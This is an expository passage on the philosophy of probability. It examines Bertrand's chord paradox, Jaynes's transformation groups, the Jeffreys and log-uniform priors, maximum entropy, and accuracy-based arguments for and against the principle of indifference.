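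The midpoint device shows that describing a procedure may not be enough to determine the probability. If the sliding straw is equally likely to stop at any distance from the centre, the answer is 1/2. Caputo and Buonocore get 1/4 by assuming that equal areas are equally probable, so the straw stops in the outer half of its range three times as often as in the inner half, but the description of the device doesn't include this assumption.

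They also discuss a device that, like the pivoting straw, starts from one fixed end of the chord. It picks a uniformly distributed point on the diameter from that end and draws the perpendicular to the diameter through that point. A coin toss decides which of the two points where this line meets the circle becomes the other end of the chord. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is then 1/4, not 1/3 as with the straw. So "fix one end and choose the other at random" is still ambiguous.

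Marinoff says he is following van Fraassen, and quotes a passage of his about needing to be told which quantity is uniform. But van Fraassen goes on to make the same objection as for the cube factory, that anyone who has been told this no longer needs the principle of indifference. The principle was supposed to turn an incompletely described physical problem into a definite one. Shackel notes that Marinoff could reply that giving a quantity a uniform distribution is itself an application of the principle. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the three answers come from different choices of quantity, and Marinoff leaves that choice to whoever asks the question.

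Shackel also denies that Bertrand's question is incomplete in the way that "How much does Fred weigh?" is when we don't know which Fred is meant. He compares it instead to asking the way to a river bank, where there may be several routes but it is clear what we want to know. The comparison is weak, because two routes can both be right, whereas 1/3 and 1/2 can't both be the probability of the same event. His better argument is that not knowing how someone chose the chord is just more ignorance. The principle is supposed to deal with ignorance, so its defenders can't refuse to apply it until we know the method.

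The distinction strategy works well for observed frequencies. Birds flying over a round flower bed trace chords across it, and so do gas particles moving between collisions with the wall of a round container. The proportion of longer chords might differ between the two without any paradox. The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Caputo and Buonocore quote, similarly thought that the answer depends on how the experiment is done, and that most natural processes give 1/2. But the principle of indifference was meant for people who don't know how the chords come about, and someone who relies on a frequency has already learned this.

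Asking how people usually draw chords would not help either. *Probability and Ambiguity* describes an experiment in which 98 people drew chords at random across a circle with an inscribed triangle. Apparently, most of them used no procedure like any of Bertrand's three.

### The search for one right answer

The physicist Jaynes (1973) gives the best-known defence of a single answer, arguing from symmetry that the probability is 1/2. Both Shackel and *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) object that his result still depends on how the chords are selected.

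One could also try to eliminate answers until only one is left. Shackel argues that we should reject the midpoint method because it gives the set of all diameters, the chords that pass through the centre, a probability of zero. This happens because all diameters have the same midpoint, and a single point has no area. Shackel thinks a probability of zero is unacceptable for such a substantial set, since there are infinitely many diameters and together they cover the whole circle.

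As stated, this objection would also count against the other two methods, because they too give the diameters a probability of zero. If the endpoints are uniform and independent, the probability that they are exactly opposite each other is zero, and if the distance from the centre is uniform, the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. The midpoint method is peculiar in that a midpoint at the centre doesn't determine which diameter we have. We could repair this by choosing a random direction whenever the midpoint is the centre, and the answer would still be 1/4. So the argument shows a defect in midpoints as labels for chords, but it is not a strong reason to reject the probability of 1/4. Even if we did reject it, the other two methods would still give conflicting answers of 1/3 and 1/2.

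The philosopher Franz Brentano had defended the answer 1/4 in manuscripts of 1915 and 1917. *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel 2024) tries to reconstruct his argument. Brentano thought the distance method fails to account for the fact that when we rotate the radius to include all the chords, points near the edge of the circle travel further than points near the centre. On average, the midpoints of the shorter chords are 3/4 of the way out and those of the longer chords 1/4 of the way out, so the shorter chords spread over three times the distance. Brentano therefore corrected the ratio of longer to shorter chords from 1:1 to 1:3, which gives 1/4.

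Shackel objects that the same correction should apply to the endpoint method. The ratio of longer to shorter chords in that method is 1:2, so the correction makes it 1:6 and the probability becomes 1/7. Brentano avoided this by using a correction of 1:3/2 for the endpoint method, which again gives 1/4, but he didn't explain where that number came from.

*Yet Another Paradox Paper* appeals to the standard meaning of "at random". Picking a number at random between 0 and 100 normally means that intervals of equal length are equally probable. The paper extends this convention to geometric objects by using the standard measure on the space that surrounds them. For chords, however, we would have to decide which space that is, because a chord can be specified either by the line it lies on or by its two endpoints on the circle. The standard measure on lines gives a probability of 1/2, and the standard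 measure on pairs of points gives 1/3. A convention about wording also doesn't determine what we should expect when we know that somebody chose a chord but not how.

### Equal weight for every method

If we don't know the method, we could treat all the methods as equally probable and average their answers, which Shackel calls meta-indifference. For Bertrand's three methods, the average is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.36. If we drop the midpoint method, it is 5/12, or about 0.42. If we keep all three and add the device with the coin toss, it is 1/3. The answer now depends on how we list the methods, just as the probability of a red book depended on how we listed the colours.

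Shackel's general version avoids short lists by using a set M of probability measures on the chords. The probability of an event is the mean of the probabilities that the members of M assign to it. But if M is infinite, we need a measure on M to weight its members. Shackel argues that the set of all probability measures on the chords has no more of a natural measure than the set of chords does.

The difficulty appears even in a small part of M that contains one distribution for each value of p between 0 and 1, where p is the probability the distribution gives to a longer chord. The mean of p is 1/2 if we treat p as uniformly distributed, but 2/3 if we treat p² as uniformly distributed. There are infinitely many other ways to weight the distributions, so being indifferent between the weightings would require a measure on them as well. Shackel concludes that the paradox recurs at every level.

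Shackel also uses meta-indifference against the distinction strategy. Marinoff could say that a longer chord has a probability only under a particular method. Shackel replies that we can always construct some average over the methods, so the general question has answers, and they conflict. He admits that the dispute is finely balanced here and that other versions of meta-indifference might avoid his objections.

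In *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) believe that such an average can give a unique answer. They imagine someone tossing a long stick onto a circle of radius 1. The stick's position across the circle is x, which runs from 0 at one edge to 2 at the other. The chord it makes is longer than a side of the triangle if x is between 1/2 and 3/2. Each way of tossing the stick corresponds to a probability distribution over x.

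Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi average over these distributions by dividing the range of x into n cells of equal width. They consider every distribution that is uniform over some of the cells and zero over the rest. There are 2^n − 1 of these, because each cell can be included or excluded and at least one must be included. These distributions can approximate any distribution over x if n is large enough. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi give them all equal weight and let n grow without limit. The average is the uniform distribution over x, so the probability of a longer chord is 1/2.

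Four cells, for example, give 15 distributions. Exchanging any two cells gives the same 15 distributions in a different order, so each cell has the same average probability, 1/4, and the two middle cells together have 1/2. The same reasoning works for any number of cells and any variable, so the averaging procedure returns the uniform distribution over the variable used to define the cells.

The other results in the paper fit this explanation. The average is 1/3 if two tossed pebbles determine the ends of the chord and the cells are equal in angle, and 1/4 if a random point is the midpoint and the cells are equal in area. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi regard these as different questions and think that Bertrand's was about straight lines, which would make 1/2 the right answer. But a stick lying across the circle also marks two points on it, and if we divide the possible pairs of points into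 cells of equal angle, the same procedure gives 1/3 for sticks. Averaging over all the ways of tossing a stick therefore leaves the original problem in place, because choosing the cells amounts to choosing the variable.

### Whether the paradox refutes the principle

In 2007 Shackel concluded that the distinction strategy fails and that there is no reason to expect the well-posing strategy to succeed, although he couldn't rule it out. He wrote that the paradox "continues to stand in refutation of the principle of indifference" as long as we require the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities to sum to the probability that one of them is true, a requirement de Finetti doubted.

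Shackel considers whether the set of chords might have a natural measure that we can't discover. Keynes did think that we might be unable to discover some probability relations. In that case the principle might be true, and the paradox would show only that we can't always apply it. But most philosophers who use the principle want it to guide rational belief, and a measure that nobody can identify can't help with that.

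By 2024 Shackel was presenting the conflict as a full paradox, because he thinks the principle also seems necessarily true. If it were false, two events could have different probabilities for us even though we had no reason to distinguish them, which he thinks makes no sense. For example, if we know only that somebody has shuffled a pack of cards, we can't reasonably expect to draw the king of hearts more than the ace of spades. His book proposes a more general principle about rational belief that would limit where the principle of indifference applies.

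The card example doesn't help much with chords. A pack is already divided into 52 cards, and we know the cards have been through a process that treats them alike. With chords, we first have to decide which sets we have no reason to distinguish. If we compare distances, we have no reason to distinguish the chords within half a radius of the centre from those further out, but we do if we compare the areas that their midpoints cover.

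A weaker principle would avoid the contradiction by requiring only that the distribution of chords stay the same when we rotate the circle. All three of Bertrand's methods satisfy this condition, as do distributions that give longer chords any other probability from 0 to 1.

Gyenis and Rédei (2015) argue in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* that the paradox threatens neither the principle of indifference nor the classical interpretation of probability, which defines an event's probability as its share of equally possible cases. They formulate the classical interpretation with Haar measures, which stay the same under a suitable group of movements, as an arc's length does when we rotate the circle. They then define labelling invariance, which requires an event to have the same probability when we relabel the possibilities and use the Haar measure that belongs to the new labels.

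Labelling invariance holds for a die, since each face has probability 1/6 whatever we call the faces. Gyenis and Rédei interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof that labelling invariance fails in general for infinite sets. Renaming an event still doesn't change its probability. If we choose chords by the endpoint method and then describe them by their midpoints, the probability that a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is still 1/3, but the midpoints are not uniformly distributed over the circle's area.

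This defence is consistent with much of what Shackel says, because it gives no way to choose labels for a chord when we know nothing about how someone drew it. Gyenis and Rédei think their reading fits how scientists use probability to model phenomena, where they can test a model against what happens. They also argue that no version of the principle of indifference could guarantee that the classical interpretation describes or predicts the world accurately.

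## Priors derived from symmetry and from entropy

Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem showed people applying the principle of indifference at the wrong level. When we treat all midpoints, or all distances from the centre, as equally probable, we rely on intuition about which events are alike. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) proposed that we instead be indifferent between problems, assigning the same probabilities in two problems if we have the same information in both.

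To apply this rule, we look for ways to redescribe a problem without changing our information, such as viewing it from another direction or measuring it in other units. The prior must have the same form under each description. Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups.

For finite lists, the method gives familiar results. When we ask about poker hands, we don't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so rearranging them shouldn't change the answer. Every card must therefore be equally likely to end up in a given position. For a position along a line, the method gives the uniform distribution. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen imagines a marksman with no skill who fires at an unknown target. The probability that the bullet lands in a given interval shouldn't depend on which point of the line we call zero. Length is the only measure that all such shifts leave unchanged,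 apart from a constant factor that cancels out of the probabilities.

### Jaynes's solution to the chord problem

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagined someone tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle of radius R drawn on it. Each straw that crosses the circle marks out a chord. We can describe the chord by its midpoint, at distance r from the centre in direction θ. Let f(r, θ) be the probability density of the midpoint per unit area. A small patch has area r·dr·dθ, so the midpoint falls in it with probability f(r, θ)·r·dr·dθ.

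Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, or the direction from which we view it. Jaynes argued that if Bertrand's question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these.

**Rotation.** Two observers who face different directions have the same problem, so f can't depend on θ. All three of Bertrand's methods meet this condition.

**Change of size.** Suppose we draw a smaller circle with the same centre. Its chords should be distributed like a scaled-down copy of those in the larger circle. Jaynes showed that f must then have the form q·r^(q−2)/(2πR^q) for some positive number q. The distance method corresponds to q = 1 and the midpoint method to q = 2, but the endpoint method doesn't have this form. If straws follow the endpoint method on one circle, a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed triangle with probability 1/3. For the same straws on a circle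 with the same centre and half the radius, the probability is about 0.48.

**Shift.** Suppose we move the circle by a distance b. The distance from the centre to a chord's midpoint changes from r to |r − b·cos θ|, so parallel straws all move by the same amount relative to the centre. The distribution can stay the same for every shift only if equal ranges of distance have equal probability. This means that f·r is constant, so q = 1 and

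f(r, θ) = 1/(2πRr)

A chord is longer than the side of the triangle if r is less than R/2. The probability of this is

∫₀^(2π) ∫₀^(R/2) [1/(2πRr)]·r dr dθ = (2π·R/2)/(2πR) = 1/2

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. The lengths of the 128 resulting chords agreed closely with the predicted distribution. Jaynes expected this because any other distribution would give different results on circles in different positions, and someone who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to produce such differences consistently. He granted that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords. The prediction therefore relies on how people toss straws as well as on the symmetry of the problem.

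Shackel objects that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one. The shift argument compares chords that lie along the same straw in two different circles. But Bertrand asked about the chords of a circle, and his question doesn't imply that choosing a chord in one circle also selects a chord on the same line in another. Jaynes wrote that "we do no violence to the problem" by imagining straws. Shackel disagrees, because imagining them already specifies how the chords are related to lines in the plane.

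Alon Drory supports this objection in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* by applying the same symmetries to other procedures. Suppose we mount a straw on a dart, throw the dart at the circle, and turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we shift the circle, the midpoint stays where the dart landed, but the chord changes. For the distribution to stay the same under shifts, the density of midpoints per unit of area must be constant, which gives a probability of 1/4.

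In another of Drory's procedures, someone stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle and walks to the edge in the direction it points. There they spin the needle again to choose the chord's direction. Changing the circle's size or position doesn't affect either angle, so these symmetries don't restrict how the angles are distributed. But we don't know which way the person was facing before either spin. If the answer can't depend on this, both angles must be uniform and independent, and the probability is 1/3.

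Jaynes's derivation is sound for straws, and it does more than pick a variable by taste. However, the requirement that the circle's position not matter is definite only once we know what stays fixed when the circle moves. That is the line for straws and the midpoint for darts, and Bertrand's question doesn't specify which to use.

### Rescaling and the log-uniform distribution

Shifts are unsuitable for quantities that must be positive, such as length or mass, because subtracting too much makes them negative. We can instead multiply such a quantity by any positive number, as we do when we change units.

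Jaynes considers two people who want to estimate the rate λ at which some event occurs, such as the clicks of a detector. Their watches run at different speeds, and neither person knows anything about the time scale of the process. The second person's number for the rate is q times the first person's. If they have priors f and g, the change-of-variables rule gives f(λ) = q·g(qλ). Since they have the same information, f and g must be the same function, so

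f(λ) = q·f(qλ)

for every positive q. Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. The density must therefore be proportional to 1/λ.

The integral of 1/λ from a to b is log(b/a). Two intervals are therefore equally probable if their endpoints have the same ratio, so the interval from 1 to 10 is as probable as the one from 10 to 100. This distribution is called log-uniform because the logarithm of the quantity is uniformly distributed.

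The log-uniform distribution removes the conflict between edge length and volume in the cube factory if we exclude sizes near zero. Van Fraassen takes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, whose face areas are between 1 and 9 cm². An edge under 2 cm is the same event as a face area under 4 cm². The probabilities are

P(edge under 2 cm) = log 2/log 3 = 0.631

P(face area under 4 cm²) = log 4/log 9 = (2·log 2)/(2·log 3) = 0.631

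Volume gives the same answer, log 8/log 27, because raising the edge length to a power multiplies its logarithm by a constant, which cancels. This also works for negative powers, so it resolves von Kries's problem about specific volume and density. The probability that the specific volume is under 2 is 0.631 in either description, instead of 1/2 using specific volume and 3/4 using density.

This doesn't answer the original question about the factory, which made cubes with any edge up to 2 cm. The integral of 1/L down to zero is infinite, so we can't scale the density to give a total probability of 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. We could assume a smallest possible cube, but the answer would depend on its size. The probability of an edge under 1 cm is 0.87 if the smallest edge is 0.01 cm, and 0.93 if it is 0.0001 cm. Jaynes regarded complete ignorance of scale as an idealisation,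 since no practical problem stays the same when we go from the size of an atom to that of a galaxy.

Indifference to units is also probably not enough to justify the log-uniform distribution when we know the range. If we convert the limits from centimetres to inches along with everything else, a uniform distribution over edge length gives the same answer in both units, and so does a uniform distribution over volume. To single out the log-uniform distribution, we have to assume something stronger, for example that an edge between 1 and 1.5 cm is as probable as one between 2 and 3 cm. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the scale, but a person who knows that all the edges are between 1 and 3 cm has some idea of it.

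### Milne's counterexample

The philosopher Peter Milne applied the log-uniform distribution to the wine and water problem. As van Fraassen presents it, we again want the probability that the 10 cc glass contains at least 5 cc of water. The proportion of water, b, lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the ratio of wine to water, x, lies between 1/9 and 9. The glass contains at least 5 cc of water if b is at least 0.5, or equivalently if x is at most 1.

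If b has a log-uniform distribution, the probability is

(log 0.9 − log 0.5)/(log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 0.267

If x has a log-uniform distribution, it is

(log 1 − log(1/9))/(log 9 − log(1/9)) = 0.5

The two answers conflict because x = (1 − b)/b, which is 1/b − 1. A log-uniform distribution stays log-uniform when we take the reciprocal of b, but not when we then subtract 1. For example, doubling b from 0.2 to 0.4 divides x by about 2.7, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 divides x by 6. A uniform distribution stays uniform under subtraction but not when we take the reciprocal. Converting b to x requires both operations, so neither distribution can have the same form in both variables.

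Because b and x have no units, a change of units gives us no reason to make either log-uniform. But the same conflict arises between quantities that do have units. If the amount of water in cubic centimetres is log-uniform, the probability of at least 5 cc of water is 0.267. If the amount of wine is log-uniform instead, that probability is 0.733. The two amounts add up to 10 cc, so they cannot both be log-uniform.

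Jaynes admitted that he didn't know how to apply his method unambiguously to the wine and water problem. He suggested that the problem might be overdetermined, meaning that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can stay the same under every possible redescription. He thought we should presume that a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise. But his method can at best find a solution if there is one, and the wine and water problem may not have one.

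### The Jeffreys prior

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys used the 1/λ form before Jaynes. According to *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996), his main reason was that it gives equivalent priors for a quantity and for its powers. In 1946 he proposed a more general rule, based on how the data would depend on the unknown quantity, which gives equivalent priors under any smooth change of variable.

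Consider a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability θ. We can calculate the Jeffreys prior for θ as follows:

1. Write down the probability of each possible result of a toss. This is θ for heads and 1 − θ for tails.
2. Take the logarithm, which gives log θ for heads and log(1 − θ) for tails.
3. Differentiate twice with respect to θ and change the sign. The results are 1/θ² for heads and 1/(1 − θ)² for tails.
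4. Average over the possible results, using their probabilities. This gives θ/θ² + (1 − θ)/(1 − θ)², which equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This average is the Fisher information, which measures how well a toss can distinguish between neighbouring values of θ.
5. Take the square root and scale it so that the total probability is 1. The prior density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))).

The resulting curve is lowest at θ = 1/2 and rises towards 0 and 1. It gives a probability of about 0.20 to values of θ below 0.1, compared with 0.1 under a uniform distribution.

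Jeffreys's rule is invariant: if we describe the coin by another quantity φ, we get the same probabilities whether we apply the rule to φ directly or apply it to θ and then convert the result. The Fisher information for φ is the Fisher information for θ multiplied by (dθ/dφ)². Jeffreys's rule uses the square root of the Fisher information, so the prior for φ is the prior for θ multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, which is the same factor as in the change-of-variables rule.

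Berger, Bernardo and Sun compare the Jeffreys prior with a uniform prior on θ, the probability of heads, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*. After 5 heads in 30 tosses, the estimate of θ is 0.188 with the uniform prior and 0.177 with the Jeffreys prior, a negligible difference in practice. The choice matters more when there are few data. After a single toss of heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 with the uniform prior and 3/4 with the Jeffreys prior.

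Jeffreys's rule needs a model of how the data arise. We can't apply it to the cube factory as van Fraassen describes it, because he doesn't specify what we will observe or how probable each observation would be for a given edge length. *The likelihood principle and reference priors*, a section of a statistics textbook, points out that the rule also depends on the planned experiment. We know equally little about the coin whether we plan to toss it a fixed number of times or until we have a fixed number of heads. Under the second plan, however, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/(θ²(1 − θ)), so the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which favours low values of θ. If the fifth head comes on the thirtieth toss, the estimate is 0.177 under the first plan and 0.164 under the second.

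There is a good practical argument for the rule when only one quantity is unknown. Berger (2025) credits Welch and Peers with showing in 1963 that the rule gives essentially optimal answers in this case by frequentist standards, which judge a method by how it performs over many repetitions. The rule can go wrong when there are several unknowns. Kass and Wasserman describe a case where several groups of measurements have different unknown means but share the same unknown spread. For a given sample mean and estimated spread from 30 observations in total, the general rule would leave us no less certain about one group's mean when estimating ten means than when estimating only one. Jeffreys found this unacceptable and treated the means separately from the spread.

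He also changed his mind about what such priors represent. In 1931 he held that a proposition has only one correct probability given a body of data. By 1955 he thought there might be many equally good methods, and that people could choose among them "by international agreement", as they do with units of measurement. Berger and colleagues similarly write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity".

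### A different symmetry for the coin

Jaynes derived another prior for the coin. He imagined people who disagree about the probability of success in an experiment because they have read conflicting newspapers. Everyone then receives the same new evidence. By Bayes's theorem, each person's new odds of success are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Jaynes defined complete ignorance as the state in which this update leaves the overall distribution of opinions unchanged.

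Multiplying the odds by a constant shifts their logarithm by a constant, so the logarithm of the odds must have a uniform distribution. The resulting density for θ is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), without the square root that appears in the Jeffreys prior. It is improper because its integral diverges at both θ = 0 and θ = 1.

Jaynes supported this prior with the example of a jar containing an unknown chemical. If one sample dissolves in water, we confidently expect every other sample to dissolve. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3. Under Jaynes's prior, almost all the weight after that one result is on the hypothesis that every sample dissolves. If one sample dissolves and another doesn't, Jaynes's prior updates to the uniform distribution. Jaynes concluded that the uniform prior is appropriate for someone who already knows that both results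 are possible.

The jar example is persuasive because we know that samples of a pure chemical behave alike, which we don't expect of the tosses of a coin. Uniformity in θ, Jeffreys's rule and Jaynes's population are all plausible ways to represent knowing nothing about θ, but they lead to three different priors.

### Maximum entropy

The methods so far are designed for people who know almost nothing. Jaynes also wanted a rule for partial information, such as an average. He proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those consistent with the information. For a finite partition with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

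H = −(p₁·log p₁ + … + pₙ·log pₙ)

The entropy of a probability distribution is zero if one possibility is certain, and greatest if all n possibilities have probability 1/n. So if we know nothing beyond the list of possibilities, maximizing entropy gives the same answer as the principle of indifference. It also has the same weakness, since the probability it gives that a book is red is 1/2 or 1/3 depending on how we list the colours.

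Suppose we know that the average roll of a die is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have this average. In one of them, the die lands on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, and the entropy is only 0.69. The distribution with the greatest entropy for this average, about 1.61, has each face about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower face. The probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

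Jaynes justified the rule by counting sequences. If we roll the die many times, there are far more possible sequences with approximately these frequencies than with any other set of frequencies that averages 4.5. This is a strong reason to expect these frequencies if all sequences with the right average are equally probable. But that is itself an assumption of indifference, and it might be false for a die with an unusual shape or weighting.

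Jaynes accepted that the predictions can fail, and thought failures could be informative. Around 1900, the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs used what amounts to maximum entropy to predict properties of matter such as heat capacities, and some of the predictions were wrong. Nobody knew then that atoms can have only certain energies, so the calculation left out that constraint. In Jaynes's account, the wrong predictions were one of the first clues to quantum theory. Physicists could learn from the error because they had measurements to compare with the predictions.

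The rule also requires information that Jaynes called testable, meaning that we can determine whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable. His example of untestable information is that someone named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100.

### Why continuous quantities need a reference measure

For a continuous quantity x with density p(x), if we replace the sum in the formula for entropy with an integral, −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx, its value depends on which variable we choose as x. Suppose we know only that the edge of a cube is at most 2 cm. Maximising the integral gives a uniform distribution over length if x is the edge length, and over volume if x is the volume. The probability of an edge under 1 cm is again 1/2 in the first case and 1/8 in the second.

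Jaynes corrected the formula by starting with a finite set of points and letting their number grow without limit. The result is

H = −∫ p(x)·log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

where m(x) is proportional to how densely the points are packed around x. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the entropy.

This makes the answer independent of the variable once we have chosen the reference measure m, but it doesn't tell us which m to choose. If we know only the range of x, the distribution with the greatest entropy is m, scaled to give a total of 1, so choosing m amounts to choosing the prior for that case. Jaynes recognised this and proposed using transformation groups to find m, then maximum entropy to take account of any further information, such as an average. This works when the problem has symmetries that determine m. Jaynes could not find such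 symmetries for the wine and water problem.

### What each method needs

| Method | What we must supply before it gives a number |
|---|---|
| Transformation groups | The changes that leave the problem the same, and what stays fixed under them. There must be enough changes to determine one distribution, but not so many that none satisfies them all. |
| Log-uniform distribution | A positive quantity for which equal ratios should be equally probable, with a lower limit above zero and an upper limit. |
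| Jeffreys prior | The probability of every possible observation for each value of the unknown quantity, including the plan for when to stop collecting data. With several unknowns, also a decision about which to treat separately. |
| Maximum entropy, finite | A partition, and any further information in testable form. |
| Maximum entropy, continuous | A range, a reference measure, and any further information in testable form. |

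## Whether ignorance should be a single probability at all

Jaynes and Jeffreys assumed that someone who knows almost nothing should still have one prior, and they looked for a rule to find it. The paradoxes can also be taken as evidence against that assumption. Suppose we know only that a square has sides of up to 2 feet. Its side is under 1 foot exactly when its area is under 1 square foot, so the square raises the same problem as the cube factory. The contradiction needs four premises:

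1. Our evidence favours no range of side lengths over another of equal width, and no range of areas over another of equal width.
2. If our evidence favours neither of two possibilities, they should have equal probability.
3. Our beliefs should form a single probability function, which gives each possibility one number and adds the numbers of possibilities that exclude each other.
4. The number for a possibility doesn't depend on how we describe it.

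If we divide the side lengths into two equal ranges, the probability that the side is under 1 foot is 1/2. If we divide the areas into four equal ranges, it is 1/4.

Most philosophers respond by rejecting the second premise, the principle of indifference. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, describes a widespread consensus that nothing even remotely like the principle is true, and includes van Fraassen, Shackel and Norton in it. She thinks this goes too far, because almost any true principle is a special case of a broader false one, so the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted version. Jaynes restricted the principle to problems that a redescription leaves unchanged, and Michael Huemer restricts it to the variables that come first in the order of explanation. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows the right restriction for most cases of interest.

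She keeps the principle because some uses of it seem clearly right. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, any credence in heads other than 1/2 looks arbitrary, where a credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). She adds that we rely on flat priors whenever we draw conclusions from medical trials. This second example is less convincing because, with plenty of data, many different priors lead to nearly the same conclusion. Trusting a large trial therefore doesn't commit us to a flat prior.

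### Whether the evidence is symmetric

Roger White defended the principle in a 2010 paper, *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, by arguing that the mistake lies in our judgements about the evidence. He calls two statements evidentially symmetric for us if our evidence supports neither more than the other. Applied to the square, his argument produces a contradiction without mentioning probability:

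- Our evidence is symmetric between a side under 1 foot and a side of 1 to 2 feet.
- It is also symmetric between an area under 1 square foot and an area of 1 to 2 square feet.
- A side under 1 foot is the same thing as an area under 1 square foot, and a side of 1 to 2 feet is the same thing as an area of 1 to 4 square feet.
- Our evidence is therefore symmetric between an area of 1 to 4 square feet and an area of 1 to 2 square feet.

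This conclusion can't be right. We have more reason to believe that the area is in the wider range, because that range contains the narrower one and nothing we know rules out an area between 2 and 4 square feet. The judgements of symmetry are therefore inconsistent even before we assign any probabilities. White concludes that at least one of them is false, even if we can't tell which, and that the inconsistency doesn't come from the principle of indifference.

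His argument assumes that symmetry is transitive: if our evidence is symmetric between X and Y, and between Y and Z, then it is symmetric between X and Z. One can question this, because evidence that favours neither of two statements might support them equally or might not allow a comparison at all. Transitivity holds for equal support but can fail when no comparison is possible. Perhaps we can't compare "under 1 square foot" with either "1 to 2" or "1 to 4", although we can compare those two ranges with each other. Both judgements of symmetry would then be true, and it would be a mistake to turn them into equal probabilities, as the principle does.

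White could reply that only equal support counts as symmetry. This protects the principle but makes it harder to use, since knowing nothing about the square no longer shows that the principle applies to it. Greaves finds White's diagnosis persuasive but thinks it only moves the difficulty elsewhere, and *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that his defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't determine whether the probability that the side is under 1 foot is 1/2, 1/4 or something else.

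### Accuracy in the worst case

White's principle applies only if our evidence is symmetric. Dmitri Gallow, in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, contrasts it with a stronger principle, under which someone with no evidence should give equal credence to every possibility they recognise. Richard Pettigrew argued for the stronger principle in 2016, treating the choice of credences as a decision aimed only at accuracy.

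As Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, explains, the ideal is to have credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. The Brier score measures how far we are from this ideal by squaring the error in each credence and adding the squares. Suppose we know that someone has a cat and a dog called Blip and Blop, but not which is which. If we have credence p that Blip is the cat and 1 − p that Blip is the dog, our inaccuracy is

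(1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)² if Blip is the cat

(0 − p)² + (1 − (1 − p))² = 2p² if Blip is the dog

With p = 0.8, the inaccuracy is 0.08 if Blip is the cat and 1.28 if Blip is the dog. With p = 1/2, it is 0.5 in both cases. Any other value of p makes either p or 1 − p greater than 1/2, so the worst case is greater than 0.5. Equal credences therefore have the lowest worst-case inaccuracy.

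The same holds for any finite number of possibilities. By symmetry, equal credences have the same inaccuracy whichever possibility is true. The Brier score is also strictly proper, so people with consistent credences expect their own to be more accurate than any others. For someone with equal credences, expected inaccuracy is a plain average over the possibilities. Any other credences therefore have a higher average inaccuracy, and so a higher worst case.

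To get from this theorem to the principle of indifference, we also need minimax, the rule that one should choose the option with the best worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that many people find this rule too extreme. Under minimax, a guaranteed £2 is better than a bet on whether the number of stars is odd that pays £1,000,000 if won and £1 if lost.

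A less cautious rule, the Hurwicz criterion, also gives some weight to the best case. If we give the best case a weight of 0.7 and the worst case 0.3, the lowest weighted inaccuracy for Blip is 0.42. A credence of either 0.7 or 0.3 that Blip is the cat achieves this, whereas a credence of 1/2 gives 0.5. So a person who is willing to risk being very wrong for the chance of being nearly right shouldn't have equal credences, and can favour either possibility.

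In *Justifying the principle of indifference* (2018), Williamson derives equal credences from the practical aim of minimising worst-case expected loss. He prefers this to the argument based on accuracy, which he thinks conflicts with the view that our credences should match our evidence. A practical argument may give us a good reason to act on equal probabilities, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports the possibilities equally.

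The accuracy argument also depends on the partition. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives the example of his six-year-old godson, who knew the names of three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election and almost nothing else. They were Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Jo Jorgensen. We can calculate the worst-case Brier score for two ways of dividing his credence, using two different lists:

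| Credences in Joe, Donald and Jo | Worst case if we list all three winners | Worst case if we list "Joe wins" and "Joe loses" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

Each way of dividing the credence minimizes the worst case on one of the lists. In 2016 Pettigrew held that people should use the most detailed list their concepts allow. He has since rejected that argument, and now thinks rationality permits a wide range of credences when there is so little evidence. The square, like the colours of light, has no most detailed list.

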